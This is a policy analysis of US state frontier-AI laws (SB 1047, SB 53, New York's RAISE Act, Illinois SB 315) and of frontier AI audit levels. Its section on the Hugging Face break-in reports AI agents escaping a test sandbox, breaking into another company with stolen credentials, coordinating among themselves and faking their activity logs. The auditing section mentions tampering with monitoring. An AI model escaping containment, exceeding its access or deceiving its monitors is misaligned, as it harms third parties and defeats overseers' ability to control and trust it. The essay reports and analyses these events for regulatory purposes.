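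This matters most for companies that publish their models' weights, because they can't take the weights back. The final bill asked only for reasonable care and held the developer responsible only if its model had caused or materially enabled the harm. But the developer's tests still had to account for later modifications. The ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk could have been a serious obstacle to publishing the weights of a very capable model. Wiener says little about the ban in his letters, which concentrate on the shutdown rule.

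Andreessen Horowitz read the shutdown rule more accurately than Wiener did. He wrote in July that amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty to shut a model down ended once the model left the developer's possession. For modified versions, the June definition limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but it set no such limit for the original model. The firm pointed this out, and the final text added the missing limit. Y Combinator's claim that the rule could work as a de facto ban on open-source AI was therefore weak by the time the bill passed.

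#### The labs had already promised to do it

Wiener also argued that the bill required little new. The large AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and he wrote in May that the testing they were already doing "would substantially meet the requirements". He wanted a law because competition might tempt companies to cut corners. The Assembly committee's staff agreed that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers "already claim to implement", and concluded that the bill's requirements were "not onerous".

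This is a good argument about testing, the main part of the bill, because a legal duty to run tests would have added little burden for a company that was going to run them anyway. It does not cover the rest of the bill. Wiener's July letter said the companies had promised safety evaluations, but it did not claim that they had agreed to yearly outside audits, 72-hour incident reports or a legal ban on release. By the Senate's final vote, he was describing the whole bill as codifying "commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made", which was an overstatement.

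A law also differs from a promise when a company would rather not comply. Suppose a developer's tests give an ambiguous result in the week before a launch, while a competitor is about to release a similar model. Under a voluntary commitment, the company alone decides whether the model is safe enough. SB 1047 would have left that decision with the company, but the company would have known that the attorney general could later ask a court to find the risk unreasonable. The bill was meant to create this legal exposure, which would have been a real constraint on developers.

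Andreessen Horowitz argued that audits and testing procedures would burden startups most, because they have few lawyers and lack the compliance departments of the largest companies. It added that there were no agreed benchmarks for AI safety, so neither companies nor auditors would know what counted as a good result. The August amendments assigned an existing state agency to write binding rules for auditors, but legislators could not fix the lack of accepted tests by amending the bill.

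#### Tort law already applied

Wiener's last premise was that developers could already be sued. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Anyone harmed by an AI model of any size could try to sue under that rule. Wiener argued that SB 1047 would clarify for developers what reasonable care meant.

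In July he also claimed that the bill's liability was "profoundly smaller" than that of existing law, because the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The bill did not have that limit at the time. According to the committee's June summary, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty without a catastrophe, and Calvin's overview lists the link between penalties and harm as an August change. Even in the final version, an imminent threat was enough.

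Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability for software was narrow, because contracts usually stop customers from suing for negligence over purely financial losses. This is true but mostly irrelevant to SB 1047, which was about mass deaths and attacks on infrastructure. Most victims of those would have no contract with the developer. The firm had a stronger argument when it said that the bill created duties that tort law did not. A careless developer that harms no one owes nothing under tort law, but it would have been violating SB 1047 from the first day of training.

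Wiener cited existing law to show that the bill added little, while the firm cited federal crimes such as building biological weapons to show that the bill was unnecessary. Taken too far, each argument weakens the case of the side making it. If the bill had added almost nothing to tort law, it would have done little for safety. It is also hard to see how the bill could have dramatically expanded liability, as the firm claimed, if existing law already dealt with these risks. The criminal laws the firm cited also punish the attacker but do nothing about a developer that carelessly gave the attacker the means.

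Andreessen Horowitz also complained that the bill was vague. At the time, a protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and the bill defined this only as something less than certainty. The August amendments switched to "reasonable care", which courts have long applied in negligence cases. They also listed factors for judging it, such as how a developer's protocol compared with those of its competitors. That answered much of the complaint, although no court has yet decided what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and "unreasonable risk" stayed in the bill.

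#### Duties before release

One of Andreessen Horowitz's objections still applied after every round of amendments. The firm argued that American technology companies have been free to research, build and publish with little regulation until their products reach consumers. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on a developer before training began, even if it never sold the model. The August amendments let developers specify their tests before release instead of before training, but they still had to write the safety protocol, meet the cybersecurity rules and have the shutdown capability in place before training began.

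The firm was right that this was new for software, but whether it was a mistake depends on what can go wrong before release. Someone could steal a model's weights while the company was still testing it, and no consumer law would help. A developer may also use a model internally for months before the public sees it. A law that applies only from product launch comes too late if those risks are serious, but if they are remote, the bill would have added paperwork to research for very little benefit. Wiener thought that the next generation of models probably would not have the dangerous capabilities the bill was about, and that perhaps no model ever would, but he saw testing as a cheap way to find out.

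### How light was it?

The final bill looks different against each of the four baselines.

Compared with no law, SB 1047 would have been a real burden on a very small number of companies. Its requirements began before a model was trained and ended five years after the developer withdrew it, when the developer could stop keeping records. Neither Wiener's letters nor Andreessen Horowitz's reply estimated what compliance would cost, so the two sides argued about the size of the burden without the most important figure. A few million dollars a year would have been minor for a company spending more than $100 million to train one model, but a delayed release could have cost far more.

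If the baseline is existing law, "light touch" is a poor description of SB 1047. California already expected reasonable care from developers whose products hurt people, so the bill mainly added requirements that applied before any disaster. Existing law did not make developers write protocols, hire auditors or hold back a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

SB 1047's testing requirements were light compared with what companies had already promised, but its other requirements were not. Companies that had taken their promises seriously, and already had a good safety protocol and strict release rules, would have had less to change than those that had only signed a statement.

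SB 1047 was light compared with the stricter proposals of the time. Wiener made this comparison when he explained the "light touch" label, and he had good grounds for it, because a licensing agency or automatic liability would have been much harsher. But this is the easiest standard to meet, so the comparison is a weak defence of the bill as a whole.

"Narrow" would have been a better word than "light touch." The bill's duties were not light, but it applied to very few developers and a short list of extreme harms. Wiener could easily have defended calling it narrow once the cost threshold was in place, and after August he could also have said that enforcement was restrained.

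### Supporters, opponents and the polls

The bill's supporters praised it for different reasons. When it cleared the legislature, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, quoted him calling it "a light touch, commonsense measure". In the same release, Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher and former Google scientist, backed it because the risks called for "legislation with real teeth". Each had a point, because the bill's fines could reach tens of millions of dollars, but the attorney general could rarely have imposed one.

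The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Their objections differed. Y Combinator asked for rules "not more burdensome than other technologies have previously enjoyed", a request that a lighter bill might have met. It also claimed that the bill could cover ordinary software such as Google's search algorithm, which the compute and cost thresholds made very unlikely. OpenAI argued in August that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models, an objection that no amendment to a California bill could have resolved.

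Both sides also claimed public support. Wiener's office cited polls showing "overwhelming, bipartisan support" but gave no numbers, sample sizes or question wording. The AI Policy Institute, which favours AI regulation, and the Chamber of Commerce each ran polls on the bill, with conflicting results.

Wording probably accounts for much of a gap like that. Few voters had read the bill, so they were mostly reacting to the pollster's description. In July a pollster could have accurately described SB 1047 as a requirement for the biggest AI companies to run safety tests, or as a new state office backed by fines of tens of millions of dollars. Most people would like the first description better. After 15 August the second description was no longer accurate, because the new office was gone and the fines depended on harm or an imminent threat. A poll taken before then is weak evidence of what voters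 thought of the bill that reached the governor.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to Kris Yotam's wiki article on the bill. (Wiener's press release gave the Senate vote as 29 to 9.) Senate opposition grew from one vote to nine even though the August amendments had made the bill milder. By then the industry had been campaigning for months, and the bill had also gained mandatory audits and an explicit ban on risky releases. The final margins were large, but short of the near-unanimity that "common sense" suggests.

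Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether an AI system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that regulation should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

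Newsom's complaint that the bill set strict standards for even "the most basic functions" of a large system was partly unfair. The duties applied to the model, so a developer had nothing extra to do each time a customer used it to summarise an email. But the developer had to meet all the duties even if it planned to sell the model only for summarising emails. Wiener would have answered that the same model might also help someone plan an attack, and that a developer can't control which use its customers want.

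Newsom wrote that California needed safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and he appointed a group of experts to advise on what should replace SB 1047. He vetoed the bill mainly because he thought it regulated the wrong things, so proving that it was light touch, as Wiener called it, would not have helped.

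## Disclosure laws: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed experts who formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that Li had opposed SB 1047.

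In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and called its approach "trust but verify". AI companies know far more than anyone else about their models, so the state would let them design their own safety practices, make them disclose what they do, and give outsiders ways to check. The group drew a comparison with cigarette makers, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. It favoured public information about risks and safeguards, incident reports, outside evaluation, and protection for employees who report conduct that is dangerous but legal. Transformer observed that most of this resembled the bill Newsom had just vetoed, but that the group barely discussed legal liability.

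Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and later revised it to follow the group's advice, according to Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025). His office's press release, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, presented the bill as enacting the recommendations of experts the governor himself had convened. A second veto would have meant rejecting their advice. The bill had also become mild enough for the Assembly committee's staff to call it "very light-touch", which helped its chances.

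### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) imposes some duties on every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include the capability thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous model, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and what it does about a model that gets around oversight during internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

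A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Most big AI companies already publish a "system card" with each new model, and a card that contains this information satisfies the law. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

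Under SB 53, developers don't need to publish a transparency report for a model they use only internally. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are not public.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office is only required to review those from developers. The office may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least about as strict as California's. In the enacted text, this provision covers only incident reporting, although Tran describes it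 as a way to satisfy the state's requirements in general.

The whistleblower chapter protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each employee who reports a concern, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

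Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. An honest and reasonable mistake does not count as a false statement. The act does not specify when a continuing failure becomes more than one violation, so the maximum penalty for such a failure is unclear. The penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under the act if they don't.

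### How a self-written standard binds a company

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that it will test every new model for help with biological weapons, and will not release one that gives expert-level help until its safeguards pass a particular trial. Managers later decide to launch such a model without the trial. SB 53 makes this a violation of state law, where otherwise it would be a broken promise that might lose the company some goodwill if anyone found out. If the company then claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework, that is a second violation.

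The law can therefore require a developer to have a policy, publish it, and follow it. The burden is greatest for companies that had been doing less than their competitors. Tran's example is Elon Musk's xAI, which drew criticism for publishing little about its safety testing.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer's framework to be any good. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" each matter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read to mean that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company could write that it brings in outside testers when its own staff think it useful. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise of "appropriate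 safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to run a named test by a named date.

A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's permission, and has up to 30 days after the change to publish the new text. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported on the latest index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger thresholds. SB 53 allows such changes, but a large developer must now explain them publicly.

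Transformer called the bill more "trust" than "verify" because, with the audit requirement gone, catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concluded that the act delivers "disclosure of intentions", whereas safety would require verified compliance.

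That criticism is fair, but the act makes insiders more useful. A large developer that ignores its published framework now breaks the law, which closes much of the gap in whistleblower protection that the working group noted. The state's general whistleblower law should therefore cover workers outside the safety team who report a breach. Published frameworks may also matter in private lawsuits, as Transformer suggested, because a judge or jury deciding what "reasonable care" means for an AI company can look at what it and its competitors said they would do.

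### What Wiener gave up

The committee's staff listed the concessions in September 2025 and wrote that they were meant "to address opposition concerns". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

The easiest cut to measure is the maximum penalty, which fell from $10 million to $1 million. For the smallest company the act counts as large, this lowered the top fine from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%. The earlier bill also tied the size of the fine to the type of violation, while the enacted text sets a single cap and has a court weigh severity case by case.

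Under the amendments, companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million no longer had to publish and follow a framework. Their only remaining requirements were the short transparency report, incident reporting and the basic whistleblower rules. The amendments also excluded every foundation model below the compute threshold.

Other cuts got less attention:

- Earlier drafts counted some kinds of incident as reportable whether or not they hurt anyone. The amendments limited these to incidents that actually cause harm.
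- Contractors lost whistleblower protection. Companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for weaknesses, and these people are well placed to see a problem.
- Assessments of risk from internal use became confidential summaries for the state, where earlier drafts had made them public.
- The attorney general lost the power to update by regulation which developers the bill covers. The Department of Technology will instead advise the legislature each year, and any change will need a new bill.
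- Cities and counties may no longer write their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The list is one-sided, and the changes it describes weakened the bill's enforcement more than they narrowed its subject matter. SB 53 still covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but fewer companies have to write a framework, fewer people can safely report a breach, and the state can do less when it learns of one.

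### The line-up compared with SB 1047

The concessions won over some of SB 1047's critics. Tran names three who praised SB 53 as more balanced: Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz; Ben Brooks, a Harvard researcher; and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Anthropic was the only major developer to back the bill openly. In its letter to the committee, it contrasted SB 53's disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 1047, co-sponsored the bill, and the registered supporters included the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and the University of California.

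Many of the earlier opponents also opposed SB 53, including the Chamber of Progress, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, though the last two were open to a deal if Wiener amended the bill further. According to Tran, OpenAI, Google and Meta lobbied against it, but the evidence on OpenAI is less clear. In August 2025 the company wrote to Newsom asking him to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name.

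The opposition's arguments changed more than its membership. In 2024, opponents warned of ruinous liability and jail for founders. SB 53 had no such liability, and Transformer reported that opponents instead complained, mostly in private meetings with Wiener's staff, about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The patchwork complaint has little to do with how burdensome the bill is, since any state law can add to a patchwork.

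The Senate passed an early text of SB 53 unanimously but approved the final one by only 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), even though the audits and nine-tenths of the penalty had been removed. That vote was close to the 30 to 9 by which the Senate had sent the much stricter SB 1047 to the governor. The governor signed SB 53 but not SB 1047.

### The RAISE Act before and after Hochul's amendments

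New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, a former Palantir employee with a master's degree in machine learning, told Transformer in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that companies had failed to keep the safety promises they made to the White House in 2023. He wanted a minimum standard that would hold even when a company faced a quarterly profit target or needed to raise money.

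Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, called both SB 1047 and RAISE as passed "very light-touch" because they let companies choose their own safeguards and did not allow private lawsuits. He was right about the choice of safeguards, but RAISE also prohibited a company from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if the company had carefully followed its own protocol.

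New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it, and Hochul did so before signing the RAISE Act in December. The table draws on Salib's and Transformer's accounts of the 2025 bill, the California committee's comparison, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, which sets out the changes.

| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | As signed, December 2025, with the agreed amendments |
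|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers spending over $100 million on training compute | Developers with models above 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million |
| Harm in question | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with a strict causal test | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, without that test |
| Safety document | Protocol with protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Framework on the same ten matters as SB 53 |
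| Release of a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Transparency report at release | No | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | None |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, with fees to cover the programme's costs |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The biggest loss was the 2025 bill's ban on releasing a model if the developer's own tests showed an unreasonable risk. Under the signed law, the developer must instead publish a summary of the test results, and can then release the model the same day unless its own framework forbids it. SB 53 works the same way.

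The change of threshold also freed some companies from the heavier duties. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be training large models without earning revenue. The $100 million spending test would have covered it. Under the signed law, it could have at most the lighter duties, and only if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

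Some amendments strengthened the RAISE Act. They halved the casualty threshold and removed the strict causal test. Hochul also added a register, under which large developers must file their ownership and contact details with the Department of Financial Services or pay $1,000 a day. The department can write further reporting rules without going back to the legislature, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. New York's attorney general can seek an injunction as well as a fine, so a developer could in principle face one before it breaks its own framework.

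It is hard to tell how far lobbying drove the amendments. According to Transformer, the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other bills. Supporters pointed to a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. But by December California's law had also been signed, and aligning RAISE with it let Hochul answer the industry's most reasonable complaint, that companies would face two different sets of rules. RAISE takes effect in January 2027, so all evidence on how disclosure works in practice comes from California.

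### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of SB 53's incident rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally block attacks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, they found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials.

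Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, days before OpenAI linked it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. According to Diario TI, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release. In late August the research nonprofit METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Mission Local reported that agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.

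SB 53 has four definitions of a critical safety incident. Three of them plainly do not fit:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury. Nobody was hurt, and the accounts describe stolen credentials and a production database, not the weights of a frontier model.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The conduct matches, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nothing in the accounts comes near the act's threshold for casualties or damage.
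- The developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or injury. OpenAI certainly lost control of its models, but again nobody was hurt. (Gluck's chart adds "loss of property" here. The enacted text does not contain those words.)

The remaining definition requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Faking activity logs looks very much like deceiving the developer's monitoring. Whether the break-in showed a material increase in catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, but hundreds of agents attacking another company without instructions is reasonable evidence that it did.

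The law makes an exception for deception that happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED concluded that the law therefore "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the exception is narrower than that, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A test built to see whether a model would falsify its logs would qualify. Reading the exception to cover any evaluation would excuse a developer from reporting whatever its models did during testing, which is when a lot of dangerous behaviour first appears. Nobody has litigated the clause, so a court might still side with OpenAI.

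Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings, so the office may not have known how the agents had behaved. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether the deception clause applied to this incident.

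It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed anything under SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so even a report filed on time might never have become public. People learned of the attack because Hugging Face announced it and OpenAI then chose to explain it.

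Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and parts of it probably would have. Its cybersecurity and shutdown rules would have applied, and its audits would have started by then. But this stronger bill had nearly the same gap, because its duty to assess a model before internal use had an exception for evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing.

New York's law would not obviously do better. Gluck says its definition of an incident is identical to California's, so the same argument over deception would apply from January 2027. The shorter deadline would start when the developer had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

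### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Anyone can check that a framework or system card exists, but the law gives no outside body a right to the access it would need to check that a company follows its framework.

OpenAI's handling of the attack shows the limits of voluntary access. It let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode said it was an "open question" what OpenAI had known and when, and that the company seemed to have carried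 on as usual despite red flags.

SB 53 requires OpenAI's framework to address how the company manages the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use, and how it responds to critical incidents. If OpenAI ignored procedures it had published, it broke the law whether or not the break-in was reportable. A breach of the framework is therefore a more promising basis for a penalty than a missing incident report, though it would be hard to prove if the framework is vaguely worded. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the hack over the summer, and in November he sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

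Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, in which their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 had not covered these cases either. A reporting law that misses several such incidents in one year gives the state much less evidence than the working group had in mind.

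OpenAI asked for changes on 22 August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quoted its proposal to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Such monitoring would have targeted conduct like the July attack, but the quoted proposal does not mention a duty to report the findings. Engadget called the request a surprising reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill" in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047, since SB 53 did not yet exist.

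In early September, without waiting for amendments to the disclosure laws they had written, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, called on AI companies to agree on a shared pace of development, with outside groups verifying that they kept to it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quoted them as saying that the pact would not replace government action, but that the technology was likely to move faster than governments could.

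*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), still defended the approach as a "critical first step" that produces evidence for later laws. It called on California to build its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treated some basic questions as unsettled a year after the signing, including how detailed a framework has to be. The report's contributors have some stake in the answer. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services. A week after the report, Newsom went well beyond disclosure by proposing safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

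From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must report yearly to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. These reports will provide the first official figures, with the incidents combined and the companies' names left out. If the office keeps to its reading of the law, the reports will not include the Hugging Face attack.

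## Mandatory outside audits

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the bill passed. Less than a year after Newsom signed SB 53, Illinois became the first state to require such audits, starting in 2028. A law that requires outside audits may not count as light touch, even if it covers only a few companies.

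An audit requirement makes a law stricter without widening its scope, and how much stricter depends partly on what the auditor may see. Illinois gives auditors a legal right to see internal documents, but they will judge a company largely against a safety framework the company wrote.

### What an auditor can find out

If a developer has promised in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, an auditor in the simplest audit reads documents and can confirm that the framework exists and that a test report is on file. To learn whether staff ran the test before launch, and whether a manager overruled the result, the auditor needs internal records and interviews. Documents, records and interviews would not reveal that the test was too easy, so to find that out the auditor has to test the model.

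*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) according to how much confidence the results justify. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or certify products and would gain business from more auditing. The paper is nevertheless the most detailed account of what each kind of access allows an auditor to conclude.

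| Level | Typical length and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
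| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and testing logs, decision records, interviews | Negligence; favourable test results picked out of a larger set; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
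| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, and AAL-2 achievable within months if companies invested in ways to protect their secrets. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

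The gap between the lowest two levels matters a great deal for a law like SB 53. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but that wouldn't show whether the company kept its promise to follow its release rule. An AAL-2 auditor could say that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that the company followed the rule for that model.

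Auditors can also draw wrong conclusions about a company from accurate findings about one part of it, which Brundage and colleagues call "abstraction errors". A company may protect its public chatbot well while staff use a riskier model internally, or it may secure its customer accounts but leave its model weights easier to steal. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed the danger. The models also faked some of their activity logs, which could have misled an auditor who sampled them even if everyone at the company was honest.

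Findings also go out of date, since a developer can give a model a new tool or loosen a filter the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to combine periodic reviews with automated monitoring and new checks after major changes, and want findings to expire when the facts behind them no longer hold.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025), which Didech introduced in February 2025, would have had a "reputable third-party auditor" assess each year whether a developer had complied with its own safety protocol. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, later put the same idea into a law modelled on California's and New York's.

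Apart from the audit, SB 315 tends to take the stricter option where California's and New York's laws differ. Its incident-reporting deadline and penalties come from New York's law. It protects whistleblowers, as California's law does but New York's does not. Large developers must register every year, rather than every two years as in New York, and pay fees that cover the programme's costs. Only the state attorney general can sue for violations. The compute and revenue thresholds are the same in all three states.

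According to Latham & Watkins, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has "substantially complied" with the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same date, so the first audits will cover obligations that are new under Illinois law, though California has required frameworks since 2026.

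The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report has to:

- state whether the developer substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviation;
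- recommend improvements;
- assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- describe the method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest;
- carry the signature of the lead auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get only a redacted copy. Brundage and colleagues propose redacted reports for outsiders and full ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. But Illinois requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

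These audits will probably fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An auditor with a right to internal records can learn much more than one who relies on the company's word. But the report does not have to include the auditor's own tests of a model, and an auditor could judge compliance without running any. The act does make outside testing easy for developers who want it. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, giving a model to a third party mainly for research or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it does not trigger the transparency report.

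The audit rules don't stop a company from releasing models after a bad report. But the report makes it much easier to discover that a company has broken its framework, which is a violation of the act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move beyond "self-reported compliance measures". Illinois won't have to rely on whistleblowers, because an outside auditor must check for violations every year.

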